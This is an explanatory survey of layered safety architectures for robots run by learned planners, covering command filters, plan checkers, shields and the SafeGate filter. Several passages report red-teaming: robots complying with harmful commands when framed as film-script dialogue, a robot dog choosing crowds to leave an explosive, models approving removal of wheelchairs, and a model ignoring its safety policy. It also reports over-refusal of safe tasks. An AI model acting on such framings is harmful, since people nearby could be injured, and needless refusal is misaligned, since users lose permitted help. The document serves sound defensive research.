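# Layered safety architectures for robots that plan with learned models

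## What these robots are and what each safety layer does

A layered safety architecture is a set of separate components that check a robot's planned actions at several points between a person's command and the movement of the motors. Engineers build them around robots that use a learned planner, which is a trained model that turns a command and the robot's observations into a sequence of actions. The model is usually a language model or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. A learned planner can handle requests and rooms that no programmer foresaw, but it can also produce a dangerous plan, and nobody can rule that out by inspecting the model.

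Safety layers act before and after the learned model plans. An input filter accepts, rejects or queries a command before planning starts. A plan checker tests the proposed plan against written rules, and a physics verifier tests whether the plan is physically possible and safe in the robot's stored description of its surroundings. Once the robot is moving, a shield replaces or corrects unsafe motor commands.

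Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to carry a hot pan from the stove to the counter while a child is elsewhere in the flat. The request is reasonable and the path is clear when the robot sets off, but the child may walk in, and someone could get burned.

### From a command to a motion

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from request to motion into functions. Perception interprets the sensor data, and a state representation records what matters about the robot and its surroundings. A planner or policy then proposes what to do, and motion planning and control turn the proposal into commands for the actuators. The sensors pick up the changes the motion makes to the world, and the loop starts again. A robot does not need a separate module for each function.

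The learned planner proposes what the robot should do. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, set out to protect systems in which a language model plans by calling functions from a fixed list. One of them, `goto`, takes the name of a destination and returns "true" if the robot got there. A plan for the pan might be to grasp it, go to the counter and put it down. Ordinary control software carries out each step. Some planners instead write a short program that calls the same kind of functions along with tools for perception. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AEI Team, 2026) describes renewed interest in this approach now that models write code so well.

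A vision-language-action model instead maps camera images and an instruction more or less directly to motor actions, with no list of named steps in between. World-action models, a newer relative, also predict what the robot will observe next. The lack of named steps makes a large difference to how the robot's decisions can be checked. A program can compare "grasp the pan" with a rule about pans, but it can check a stream of joint positions only as a movement, because the object to be picked up is implicit.

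*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested current general-purpose models as robot planners, cites an NVIDIA comparison between the language model GPT-6 Astra and π0.5, a vision-language-action model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded far more often on a set of simulated tasks but took about 285 times as long per call. Hybrid systems combine the two kinds of model because of this trade-off between success rate and speed. In one that *LEASH* describes, π0.5 proposes short stretches of movement and GPT-6 Astra accepts or corrects them.

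A neuro-symbolic robot combines learned models with explicit symbols, rules or logic that a program can check. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the symbolic part to make assumptions and guarantees formally checkable, and the neural part to handle perception and language at scale, which purely symbolic methods cannot do. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a robot that knows two places and one action has a vocabulary of two expressions, `goto(region_1)` and `goto(region_2)`. Any plan is a sequence of these expressions, which a program can test against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time. A rule can mention only what has a symbol, so a designer cannot write a rule about hot pans if the vocabulary has no term for "hot".

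### The scene model

The symbols have to refer to something. A scene model is the robot's stored description of its surroundings: objects, people and places, with their properties and relations. A common form is the 3D scene graph, which Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026), in *3D Scene Graphs*, define as

$$G = (V, V_g, V_f, E, E_f, [L])$$

Here $V$ is the set of nodes, which stand for things like a pan, a person or a room. $V_g$ ties each node to the points it occupies in the robot's 3D map, and $V_f$ gives it attributes such as shape, colour, material or "open". Each edge in $E$ links two nodes, and $E_f$ records the relation between them, which may be spatial ("contained in") or functional (a switch controls a light). The optional $L$ sorts nodes into levels, with objects inside rooms and rooms inside floors. Any of these parts may change over time. For the pan task, a small graph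 could look like this:

```
NODES
kitchen   room
hall      room
stove     object    burner: off
pan       object    hot: yes
counter   object    free area: 40 x 60 cm
robot     agent     gripper: empty
child     person    last seen: 40 s ago

EDGES
pan       -- on top of -->    stove
stove     -- in -->           kitchen
counter   -- in -->           kitchen
robot     -- in -->           kitchen
child     -- in -->           hall
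hall      -- leads to -->     kitchen
```

To create the node for the pan, the software usually starts from a camera image. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to the pan, and a depth camera measures the distance to each of them. The software combines these distances with the camera's position and direction to turn each pixel into a point in the room. It repeats this from other viewpoints, uses position, overlap and appearance to match groups of points that belong to the same object, and merges them, for instance by a majority vote on the label. It then adds edges by using geometric tests to find objects that overlap or lie close together, and a language model may name the relation. Most pipelines need a depth camera or a laser scanner, but *RGB-only Active 3D Scene Graph Generation for Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026) presents a method that needs only ordinary colour cameras,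 including fixed ones in the building.

Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early error carries through to later steps. Rotondi and colleagues list duplicated, fragmented and missing nodes among the resulting errors. People and objects also move while the camera points elsewhere, and most systems keep a single estimate of the scene and don't record how uncertain it is. In the graph above, the child was in the hall forty seconds ago and could easily have reached the kitchen since then.

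A scene model can also omit relations between objects. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that must move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm follows a collision-free path but still pulls the pitcher to the floor, because the scene model had no edge linking the pitcher to the lamp.

Heat is especially difficult to detect because colour and depth cameras do not measure temperature. The entry "hot: yes" has to come from a thermal sensor or from the robot's memory of what happened on the stove. The benchmark by Zhu and colleagues includes such a case, in which the robot moves a freshly heated pan on to a wooden board and then hears the instruction "Put the pan in my hands."

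A trial by Ravichandran and colleagues shows how much depends on these entries. They had an attacker tell a robot to find a person and run into them. The scene model contained no person at first, so the checker imposed no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot's mapping software had added a person, the checker generated a rule that kept the robot away. This sequence is harmless if the mapping is quick and correct, and the researchers list an accurate world model as a requirement of their method.

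### Hazard, harm and task success

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) sets out three basic terms from the machinery standard ISO 12100. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface. A hazardous situation arises when circumstances put a person within the hazard's reach. Harm is the injury or damage that may follow. For example, a hot pan remains a hazard until it cools, whatever the robot does. The hazardous situation begins when a child comes close enough to touch the pan or catch a splash from it, and the burn is the harm. Since the robot cannot cool the pan, the safety layers have to keep the child from getting that close.

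Obi and colleagues write a hazardous situation as $hs(\eta, p, s)$, meaning that person $p$ is within reach of hazard $\eta$ in state $s$. They call a command operationally safe if none of the states the robot passes through while carrying it out is a foreseeable hazardous situation. Because the definition covers only foreseeable situations, a robot can satisfy it and still hurt someone in a way that nobody had listed.

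A safety property like this one covers every moment of the run. Task success covers only the result: is the pan on the counter? Zhu and colleagues keep the two apart by sorting each run into harm, safe success or safe incomplete, with harm taking precedence. In one of their trials GPT-6 Astra brought a cup of milk to the requested basket, as asked, but carried it directly over a power strip. That run counts as harm. (Their label takes in potential harm as well as actual damage, so it covers much of what ISO 12100 would call a hazardous situation.)

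A robot can also avoid harm by doing too little. In the same study, the Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but reached a safe success in only 28.2% of them. On a physical arm, with a mannequin's hand on the table, four of the five general-purpose models declined both to move a cleaver around the hand and to pass it a small knife. Each model tried each task only once, so these results are closer to anecdotes than rates. A kitchen robot that will not lift a pan while anyone is in the room avoids harm but is useless. When a safety layer rejects or stops a safe action, the error is called a false block.

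Leaving a task unfinished can be unsafe. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot that abandons a request while holding a filled container still has to steady the load or set it down.

### The layers in order

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) groups safety mechanisms by whether they act during planning, action generation, or execution. The layers described below act before or after the learned planner runs and do not change the model itself.

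| Layer | Input | Output | Typical time scale | Hazards it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The command, a description of the scene, facts about the user | Accept, reject or ask | Seconds, once per command | Dangerous requests, missing information |
| Plan checker | The planned steps, written rules, the scene model | Pass or fail, sometimes with a safer plan | Seconds if a language model takes part, once per plan or step | Forbidden actions, steps in the wrong order |
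| Physics verifier | The planned steps, with shapes, positions and masses from the scene model | Feasible or not, with the predicted collision, fall or spill | Depends on the detail of the simulation, before the motion starts | Blocked paths, unstable grasps, loads too heavy for the arm |
| Shield, with verified limits and a fallback | Measured positions and speeds, the next motor command | The same command, a corrected one, or a switch to the fallback | Milliseconds, many times a second | People or obstacles coming too close, too much speed or force |

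The last row includes a control envelope and a fallback controller. The control envelope lists the commands the robot may issue in each state. Engineers call the envelope verified when they have proved that, under stated assumptions, staying within it keeps the robot in a safe set, which is a set of states from which the robot can still avoid everything forbidden. The fallback controller is simple and trusted, and takes over when the main controller proposes something unsafe.

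Each layer uses its own description of the world. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), the high-level planner handles forbidden goals and unsafe task sequences, the motion planner handles feasibility and resource limits, and the controller handles collision avoidance and stability. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a monitor for robots that work next to people, is an example of a fast layer. It compares the current state with set thresholds for distance, velocity and force. Thresholds of this kind do not distinguish between types of object, such as a sponge and a hot pan. The monitor then assigns one of four risk levels, from "safe" to "emergency", which determines the actions the robot may take.

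Conversely, a filter that reads only words can miss physical hazards. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an instruction with no harmful language can still lead to a hazardous action, and that text-based checks do not establish whether a movement respects the limits of the hardware or the room. Some shields do take account of meaning. *CSF* (2026) reports trials in which a humanoid robot received a command to punch or kick an object. The robot carried out the movement when only the object was present, but the filter redirected it when the camera also detected a person.

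The safety layers' response times differ by a factor of roughly a thousand. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a safety review by GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose language model, took about 12 seconds, and a fast model that returned only a score took 1.5 to 2 seconds. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports that filtering a command and sending it to a robot steered by a human operator took 5.5 to 5.7 milliseconds on average and 22.2 milliseconds at most. A child walking at one metre per second covers about 12 metres during the slow review, up to 2 metres during the fast one, and about 2 centimetres during the filter's slowest cycle. Sensing and braking take additional time.

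Even a shield can add seconds of computing time. A complete call of the filter in *CSF* takes 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds, but the filter also needs reference movements. With one of the four motion generators tested, preparing them raised the time to produce a four-second movement from 1.61 to 7.60 seconds.

### What each layer needs to know about the pan

The input filter has to identify which pan the speaker means and detect that it is hot. It should also identify who is speaking, since the same words from a small child call for a different answer, and determine whether children live in the flat. Obi and colleagues' filter explicitly flags unknown facts about the user so that the robot asks about them instead of assuming.

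The plan checker relies mainly on the order of the steps and the labels on the objects. It checks that there is a clear space on the counter before the robot lifts the pan, and that no step hands the pan to a person or puts it down on something flammable. It can do this only if the scene model marks the pan as hot and the tea towel as flammable.

The physics verifier needs the pan's weight, what is in it and how full it is, the direction of its handle, how firmly the gripper can hold it, and how much room the arm has beside the extractor hood. Scene graphs seldom contain all of this. Rotondi and colleagues treat mass and material properties as attributes still to be added.

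All of these checks may finish before the child appears. The shield then needs the child's current position and speed, and the arm's speed and stopping distance. It also needs a measure of how far hot oil can fly, because a sudden stop that would be right with an empty gripper may throw the pan's contents forward.

The fallback controller needs information about where it can put the pan. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a mug, which can set the mug down as a fallback only if there is a suitable surface nearby and the arm can reach it. Halfway between the stove and the counter there may be no such surface, and a robot that freezes there could be holding a hot pan at the height of the child's face.

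## Why the checks are divided into layers

The checks on the hot pan depend on facts that become available at different times. The command comes first. The cameras then show the kitchen, but no check can be certain where the arm and the child will be in four seconds until that time has passed. Bensalem and colleagues argue from this order of events that no single check, however well designed, can establish that a robot run by a language model is safe, and that at least three separately certified stages are needed.

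### The argument from timing

The paper's example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check whether the residents are well and have drunk enough, bring water to anyone who needs it, and leave people alone during rest periods. A "user layer" compares the plan with the caregiver's intent, the home's policies and ethical rules, and would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. An "operational layer" then uses the sensors to decide whether the robot is certified for its surroundings. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and allows a dim corridor at reduced speed. While the robot moves, a "functional layer" stops it if a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the arm's force when it hands over the water.

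The user layer acts as an input filter and performs some of the checks of a plan checker, and the functional layer contains the shield. The operational layer uses the same sensor data as a physics verifier but checks more broadly whether the robot should be working in its current environment at all.

Bensalem and colleagues order the information available to the layers as

$$\mathcal{I}_U \subset \mathcal{I}_O \subset \mathcal{I}_F$$

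$\mathcal{I}_U$ contains the request, the user's role and the policies. $\mathcal{I}_O$ adds the sensor data and the estimated state of the world, and $\mathcal{I}_F$ adds the actual movement and control commands over time. Suppose the robot receives the same request and makes the same plan on two days, but room 15 is closed on only one of them. A checker that has only $\mathcal{I}_U$ gets identical inputs on both days, so it must return the same verdict, which is wrong on one of them. Similarly, two runs can share a plan and a corridor but end differently because a wheel slips in one of them. Each addition therefore matters as long as such differences have a non-zero chance of occurring, as they do in any real building.

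The paper derives three requirements from this. First, because physical actions are usually irreversible, the plan's meaning must be approved before execution, using only the information the system has before it observes the world. Second, the surroundings must be checked once sensor data is available. Otherwise the checker has to assume what the room is like, or allow for the worst possible room and block nearly everything. Third, the motion must be checked in the control loop, because the trajectory does not exist any earlier. A simulation can predict the trajectory, but errors in the simulation carry over into the prediction.

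The argument for separate stages is that merging any two has a drawback. For example, suppose one check covers both the meaning of a request and the robot's surroundings. If it runs before sensing, it must rely on an assumption about whether room 15 is open. If it runs after sensing, the robot may already have started on a plan that nobody was authorized to request.

The motion controller can guarantee collision avoidance only on the assumption that the robot is in approved surroundings and under the speed limit. If the surroundings check were merged with motion control, its result would depend on a trajectory that changes at every control step, so the controller could not treat that assumption as fixed. Merging them would also remove the separate step that decides how much autonomy the robot should have in its current location.

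The remaining option is to combine the check on meaning and the control of motion in one component. They run at different times on different information, so the component still has to do one and then the other. Bensalem and colleagues call this an implicit reconstruction of the layers. An outside auditor cannot see the boundary between the layers or measure how often each part fails, and the paper's probability bounds for the whole system depend on those measurements.

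### Commands that are harmful only in a particular scene

The weakest part of the argument is the requirement that a check on meaning use no observation. Whether a command is harmful often depends on the scene. One instruction in the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues is "Put the item on the left into the water on the right," where the item is a phone. A filter that checks only the text has no basis for rejecting this instruction, which would be harmless if the item were a potato.

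Working command filters therefore use information about the scene. The first gate in Zhu and colleagues' system receives the instruction and the current image from every camera on the robot. The filter by Obi and colleagues analyses the command alone, then adds a description of the scene, and then adds facts about the user. They compared it with SELP, an earlier system that takes its constraints only from the command text. On ten simulated tasks in which a critical fact was missing, such as "bring the bottle to the person", SELP authorised all ten. RoboGuard also authorised all ten even though it uses a model of the scene, so access to the scene was not enough by itself. Obi and colleagues' filter, which asks about critical unknowns, blocked them.

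Irreversibility is a good reason to check a command before the robot acts, but not before it looks at its surroundings. The robot can take a camera image while standing still, without committing to any action. Checking the command and scene together would be too late only if the robot had to act in order to see, which does sometimes happen. For example, the robot that an attacker told to run into a person had to explore before its scene model contained anyone. A filter can check the words of such a command alone, or allow some exploration and check again.

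A defender of the argument could appeal to how Bensalem and colleagues define semantic safety. In their definition, it depends only on the request, the user's role and the policies, so it is mostly a matter of permission, such as whether this caregiver may send the robot to room 12. A danger that arises from the command and the scene together would then belong to the operational layer, which has all of the user layer's information and more. But that layer's stated job is to decide whether the robot is within its certified surroundings, and a kitchen that contains a phone and a bowl of water would pass that check. Someone would have to add a check on the combination of command and scene, and the operational layer would then decide much of what people ordinarily mean by a harmful command.

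The case against merging the surroundings check with motion control is also not clear-cut. In the paper's appendix, the operational layer keeps checking during execution, so the controller relies on a verdict that can change, though more slowly than its commands. And the claim that nobody can determine in advance whether a motion is safe applies only to shared spaces. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that industrial standards long relied on mapping an arm's path and limiting the risk with a cage or a laser tripwire.

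Implicit reconstruction makes the thesis hard to refute. If someone built a single component that handled meaning, surroundings and motion, the paper would count it as three layers with hidden boundaries. What remains is a claim about certification, that an auditor needs to see a separate verdict for each stage. That seems right to the extent that anyone wants to measure the stages separately, but one program could log three verdicts. (Bensalem and colleagues would presumably call that three layers too.)

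They acknowledge that the evidence they cite is suggestive at most. On a benchmark of sixteen popular software agents, none scored above 60% for safety, and the agents scored much lower on safe behaviour (30.4%) than on safe content (68.4%).

A check cannot use information that does not exist yet, so a robot in a shared space needs at least one check that runs while it moves. Another check has to finish before the first action that cannot be undone, and new facts can invalidate an earlier approval. These requirements do not mean that there must be exactly three layers. Zhu and colleagues also use three gates, but all of theirs rely on camera images. The gates run at the start of the task, before each action, and just before the robot opens its gripper or pours. The last gate is there because letting go of an object may have become unsafe since the action began.

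### Keeping the guard separate from the planner

Timing doesn't rule out having the planner run all these checks on itself, but Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue against it in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. Their position paper calls for checks that are separate from the planner and impossible to bypass.

Robot safety can be divided into three kinds. Action safety concerns physical limits: the robot avoids collisions, keeps its joints within range and does not press too hard. Decision safety concerns whether an action is appropriate in context. For instance, a robot arm can put a soft toy on a hot stove without exceeding any physical limit. Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time. A robot that carries a pan past a child at an adequate distance but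 swerves without warning could still lack human-centred safety.

No single mechanism handles every kind of risk well. A filter on motor commands cannot detect when handing over a knife is dangerous, and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a monitoring layer, which estimates risk from the outputs of perception, planning and control, and two gates that act on the estimates. The decision gate can reject a plan, which forces the robot to replan or ask the user. The action gate is a shield that makes the final check before commands reach the motors. Every plan and command has to pass through the gates. The monitoring layer and gates should share no parameters or training objective with the planner, and as little training data as possible, so that one error is less likely to make both fail. This separation would also let engineers test or replace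 one part without retraining the rest.

One reason for this separation comes from tests by Barez and colleagues, in which AI-controlled robots refused direct commands to hurt people but complied when the request came as dialogue for a film script. One commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to leave an explosive. Barez proposes a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, neither of which depends on the model being right. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* similarly concludes from the history of robotics that stronger guarantees often require separating safety from capability.

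A gate that cannot be bypassed checks every command, but it can still get one wrong. Kim and colleagues support their design with worked examples, not experiments, and they acknowledge that keeping the gates independent of the planner is a serious difficulty. The action gate can be ordinary control software that shares nothing with the planner. The decision gate needs information about objects such as toys, stoves and knives, which in practice tends to require another large pretrained model, and such models share much of their training data. The gates are therefore least independent of the planner on questions of meaning, where the planner's mistakes are hardest to foresee. Two strict gates can also block so much that the robot does very little.

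### The case for safety inside the model

The opposite view is that the planner itself should be safe. The strongest argument for it is that written rules cover only what their writers anticipated, and a home will produce combinations they did not. Obi and colleagues, who built an external filter, concede that constraint-based checks miss whatever the engineer did not think to check.

A large model has learned a lot about phones, water, allergies and hot oil, and can apply it to combinations that aren't on any list. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) tests for this kind of knowledge, for example whether a model recognises that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. A planner with this knowledge can also use it early, by choosing a route that keeps a pan of hot oil away from a child, whereas a late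 intervention may leave the robot standing in the kitchen with the pan.

The case for safety training is even stronger for vision-language-action models, because they produce movements without named steps for a rule to test, and training can shape the movement itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) adds that small deviations can accumulate over a long task into something physically unsafe, which is a reason to discourage them during training.

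Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, show how this can work. A vision-language model first scores camera images from practice runs on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. The researchers calibrate the scores with one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The result is a safety margin $\ell$, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it has violated a constraint. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate from these margins whether the robot can still stay safe. The underlying quantity is

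$$V^s(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t \, \ell(s_t)$$

The formula finds the worst moment $t$ of each behaviour $\pi$ starting from state $s$, then picks the behaviour whose worst moment is best. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later moments. If $V^s(s)$ is negative, every behaviour from $s$ leads to a violation, so the critic in effect learns an approximate safe set.

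The critic's estimate then determines what the robot's model learns from each situation. The model trains only to do the task where the critic rates its action as safe, and only to return to safety everywhere else. Once trained, it runs without a shield. SafeVLA, the earlier method that Tayal and Nambi compare against, weighs expected harm against task reward throughout training, which can make a robot too cautious even where there is no danger. Across five navigation and manipulation environments, the new method reduced the accumulated penalty for safety violations by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

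These are good results, but they do not show that a shield is unnecessary. On average 43% of SafeVLA's safety cost remains, and the experiments compare two ways of training a model without comparing either to an external shield. The critic learns from limited data and from another model's scores, so Tayal and Nambi report measured safety but offer no guarantee. Most of the scoring questions concern obstacles, although those for the indoor household-style tasks include dangerous equipment and fragile objects. Avoiding obstacles is what conventional shields already do best. The experiments provide less evidence about the unforeseen combinations that make trained-in safety attractive.

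Kim and colleagues argue that even a well-trained model will meet situations unlike its training data, and that nothing then stops its mistakes from reaching the motors. The data also contains the fewest examples of the worst cases, because catastrophes are rare. Bensalem and colleagues regard training as a complement to external checks. They leave open whether training could replace the checks, but think certification requirements make that unlikely.

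External checks can also work without a fixed list of constraints. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works out its constraints from what the robot observes, without a prior map or safety specification. For example, the same hallway can require different behaviour when it is crowded than when it is empty. This approach reduces the trained planner's advantage, but the guard then depends on contextual reasoning that can itself be wrong.

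Google DeepMind trains safety into its robot models but does not rely on that training alone. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes the company's new reasoning model as its safest yet on benchmarks for following safety constraints and for dealing with people nearby. The model can stop a robot when someone comes too close. Yet for its vision-language-action model that runs on the robot, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends a layered approach, with a separate reasoning model handling high-level semantic safety. If both models come from the same family, the worry about shared errors applies here too.

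### Rules, checkpoints and training together

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues for combining the approaches. Its premise is that a robot's safety depends on context, while a chatbot's mostly does not. A chatbot can refuse to give anyone bomb-making instructions, but whether a robot can safely pour hot water depends on whether it is pouring into a mug or onto someone's hand.

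Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) recommends three defences. Developers should give the model explicit rules, sometimes called an AI constitution, which can go in the standing instructions it receives before any request. They should put safety checkpoints at several stages, so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole system. They should also train the model on data that includes safety information, so that it learns when an action is safe.

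The three layers have different weaknesses. People can read and amend a written rule, but the model may not follow it. In some of Zhu and colleagues' simulated runs, the model Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the safety policy in its instructions. Training can cover cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but people cannot directly read what the model has learned. A checkpoint can block any action the planner proposes, but only if it detects the danger.

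Zhu and colleagues came close to testing the combination. They gave the same written policy to the planner and the gates, and they used commercial models that already had some safety training. Without the policy and gates, harm rates for the six models ranged from 9% in simulation to 77% on a physical arm, though the 77% comes from only 13 runs. With them, GPT-6 Astra's rate in simulation fell from 11.2% to zero in 276 runs. The first gate blocked about half of the unsafe requests in simulation, and the planner refused the rest. The researchers did not test the policy and the gates separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

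The weaker GPT-6 Luna still caused harm in 12.7% of simulated runs, down from 61.2%. Some of that harm came from clumsy movement, but the model also proposed more unsafe actions, and some of them passed the gates. Even a good gate that misses only one unsafe action in a hundred will let through ten times as many if the planner proposes ten times as many.

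## Screening commands before the robot plans

The input filter, the earliest of these gates, receives a command, such as "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom", and whatever the robot knows about the home and the people in it. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sorts commands into four conditions. A clear command is feasible and permitted and has one sensible reading, so the robot should carry it out. An ambiguous command has several readings that lead to different actions, so the robot should ask. The robot should refuse an infeasible command, which needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks, and an unsafe command, which breaks a safety rule or comes from someone not entitled to give it.

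Carrying out an unsafe command can injure someone, while an unnecessary question takes only a little of the user's time. This difference favours a cautious filter. Such a filter may also block safe commands, so a test has to count these false blocks as well as the unsafe commands that get through.

### Why a chatbot's filter is not enough

Chatbot filters look for content that is harmful in any context, so they miss commands whose danger depends on the robot's surroundings, such as one that would put a phone into water. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues note in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) that even "move forward" can be catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

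Google DeepMind evaluates harmful content and physical safety separately. Its reasoning model for robots, Gemini Robotics ER 2, complies with the company's harmful-content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. The model card also reports gains on physical-safety benchmarks, but a good harmful-content score is only weak evidence of physical safety.

Some commands are harmful almost anywhere, and language models have approved those too. Lindahl (2025) describes a study by King's College London, the University of Birmingham and Carnegie Mellon University in which every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several also rated a robot intimidating office workers with a kitchen knife as acceptable or feasible. The study first circulated in 2024, and current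 models refuse such requests far more reliably.

### How SafeGate analyses a command

SafeGate, a filter by Obi and colleagues, gives a language model the command, a profile of the person the robot is serving, and descriptions of the scene and the robot's physical limits, sensors and skills. The model lists what could go wrong, and fixed rules use that list to determine whether to authorise, defer or reject the command.

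It then works through a hazard analysis matrix with three levels (the command alone, then the scene, then the user) and four categories. The categories adapt ideas from ISO 12100 and from ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. For the bottle, the twelve cells might look like this:

| Level | Physical: injury or damage | Psychological: fear, loss of privacy or dignity | Operational: beyond what the robot can safely do | Consequential: a dangerous result |
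|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The bottle breaks | None | The gripper slips on wet glass | The contents are harmful to drink |
| Environment | Liquid spills in the hall | The robot enters a bedroom unannounced | Several bottles in the fridge look alike | Someone trips over the bottle later |
| User | The person cannot hold a heavy bottle | The robot frightens the person | The robot cannot tell which person to serve | The person is a child or has an allergy |

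For each hazard, the model records how the harm would happen, how severe it would be, whether the robot can prevent it, and how confident the model is. It also lists missing facts and marks those critical to the decision.

The next stage matches each hazard to a template from a library written by people. Each template contains the conditions that would prevent one class of hazard. The software replaces the template's variables with the objects in the command. Obi and colleagues wrote the initial library. They accept that no library can cover every hazard in a home, so the software flags any hazard without a template as "unbound".

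The decision rules then run in a fixed order, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

| Rule | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A matched hazard is severe (high or critical) and the robot cannot prevent it | Reject |
| R1b | A matched hazard is severe and the model does not know whether the robot can prevent it | Defer and ask the user |
| R2 | Any hazard has no template | Defer until someone adds a template |
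| R3 | A critical fact is missing | Defer and ask the user |
| R3b | A matched hazard is critical but the model is unsure that it exists | Defer and ask the user |
| R4 | None of the above | Authorise |

Suppose the model's hazard list includes an entry that the bottle may contain something harmful to drink. The model rates the hazard as high, classifies it as preventable if the robot confirms the contents first, and marks the contents and the recipient's age as critical unknowns. If every hazard on the list has a template, R3 applies rather than R1 or R2, and the robot asks what is in the bottle and who it is for.

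The model then repeats the analysis with the answer. If the bottle holds water and the recipient is an adult, no critical information is missing and R4 authorises the command. If it holds drain cleaner and the recipient is a toddler, the model should report a severe hazard that the robot cannot prevent, and R1 rejects the command.

The rules can have odd effects. If the list also includes the risk of startling someone who is asleep, and the library has no template for that risk, R2 applies before R3. An answer about the bottle then cannot lift the deferral, and the robot will not fetch a drink until somebody writes a new safety template. R2 has no severity threshold, so even a negligible hazard can trigger it. R1 by default applies only to hazards rated "high" or above, so a command whose hazard the model rates as moderate can pass even when the robot has no way to prevent the harm.

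Once SafeGate authorises a command, it combines the conditions from the matched templates into a contract. The contract contains invariants, which must hold throughout; guards, which must hold before a particular action; and abort conditions, which stop the robot. For the bottle, a guard might require the person to be awake before the handover. The planner receives the contract as plain-language constraints. A verifier then steps through the resulting plan symbolically, and SafeGate rejects the command if repeated repairs do not remove the violations. A monitor checks the contract again before and after each action. After a violation, it blocks every further action, which would include putting the bottle down.

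### SafeGate's results on 230 commands

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on a synthetic benchmark of 230 commands for assistance, navigation and manipulation, which they labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. SafeGate used GPT-4o as its language model. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same information in a single prompt and asked each model for a three-way verdict.

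| Filter | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Safe commands deferred | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate with GPT-4o | 92.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 79.5% | 71.7% |

The comparison with GPT-4o is the most informative because SafeGate uses the same underlying model. On its own, GPT-4o authorised 43 of the 83 safe commands and treated requests like "bring the towel from the shelf" as if they needed clarification. With SafeGate's matrix, templates and rules, it authorised 77 of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. SELP and RoboGuard, two systems that rely on constraints, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands.

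SafeGate did much worse on ambiguous commands, shown in the last column. The right response to these is to ask a question, which SafeGate did for about 13 of 46 and GPT-4o on its own did for 42. Obi and colleagues suggest that SafeGate resolved some of the others through its structured analysis, though they agree that deferral needs more work. By their own labels, those commands still called for a question. Authorising one means guessing at a fact that nobody supplied, and the zero in the table does not count such guesses. SafeGate may accept so many safe commands partly because it seldom asks about any command.

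The benchmark also favours SafeGate because the same team wrote the test commands and the first templates. The library therefore probably fits the hazards in the test better than those in a stranger's home. Unfamiliar hazards would trigger R2 more often, so a smaller share of safe commands would get through. Even within the benchmark, the true failure rate could be about 3% despite no failures in 100 trials.

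The ten simulated tasks that lacked a critical fact were part of a test of 30 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. Ten others involved actions that go smoothly but leave a hazard behind. SafeGate blocked all 30, but every scenario was hazardous, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored just as well. Obi and colleagues also ran SafeGate on a physical robot but report only qualitative results from those trials.

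### Hazards that the model never names

SafeGate's rules are deterministic, but they apply to a list generated by a language model, so SafeGate relies on the model to identify hazards that an engineer would otherwise have to foresee. If the list omits the possibility that the bottle contains something other than a drink, there is no hazard to match or missing fact to ask about, and R4 authorises the command by default. Users get no warning of such an omission, although they will notice when too long a list causes false blocks through R2.

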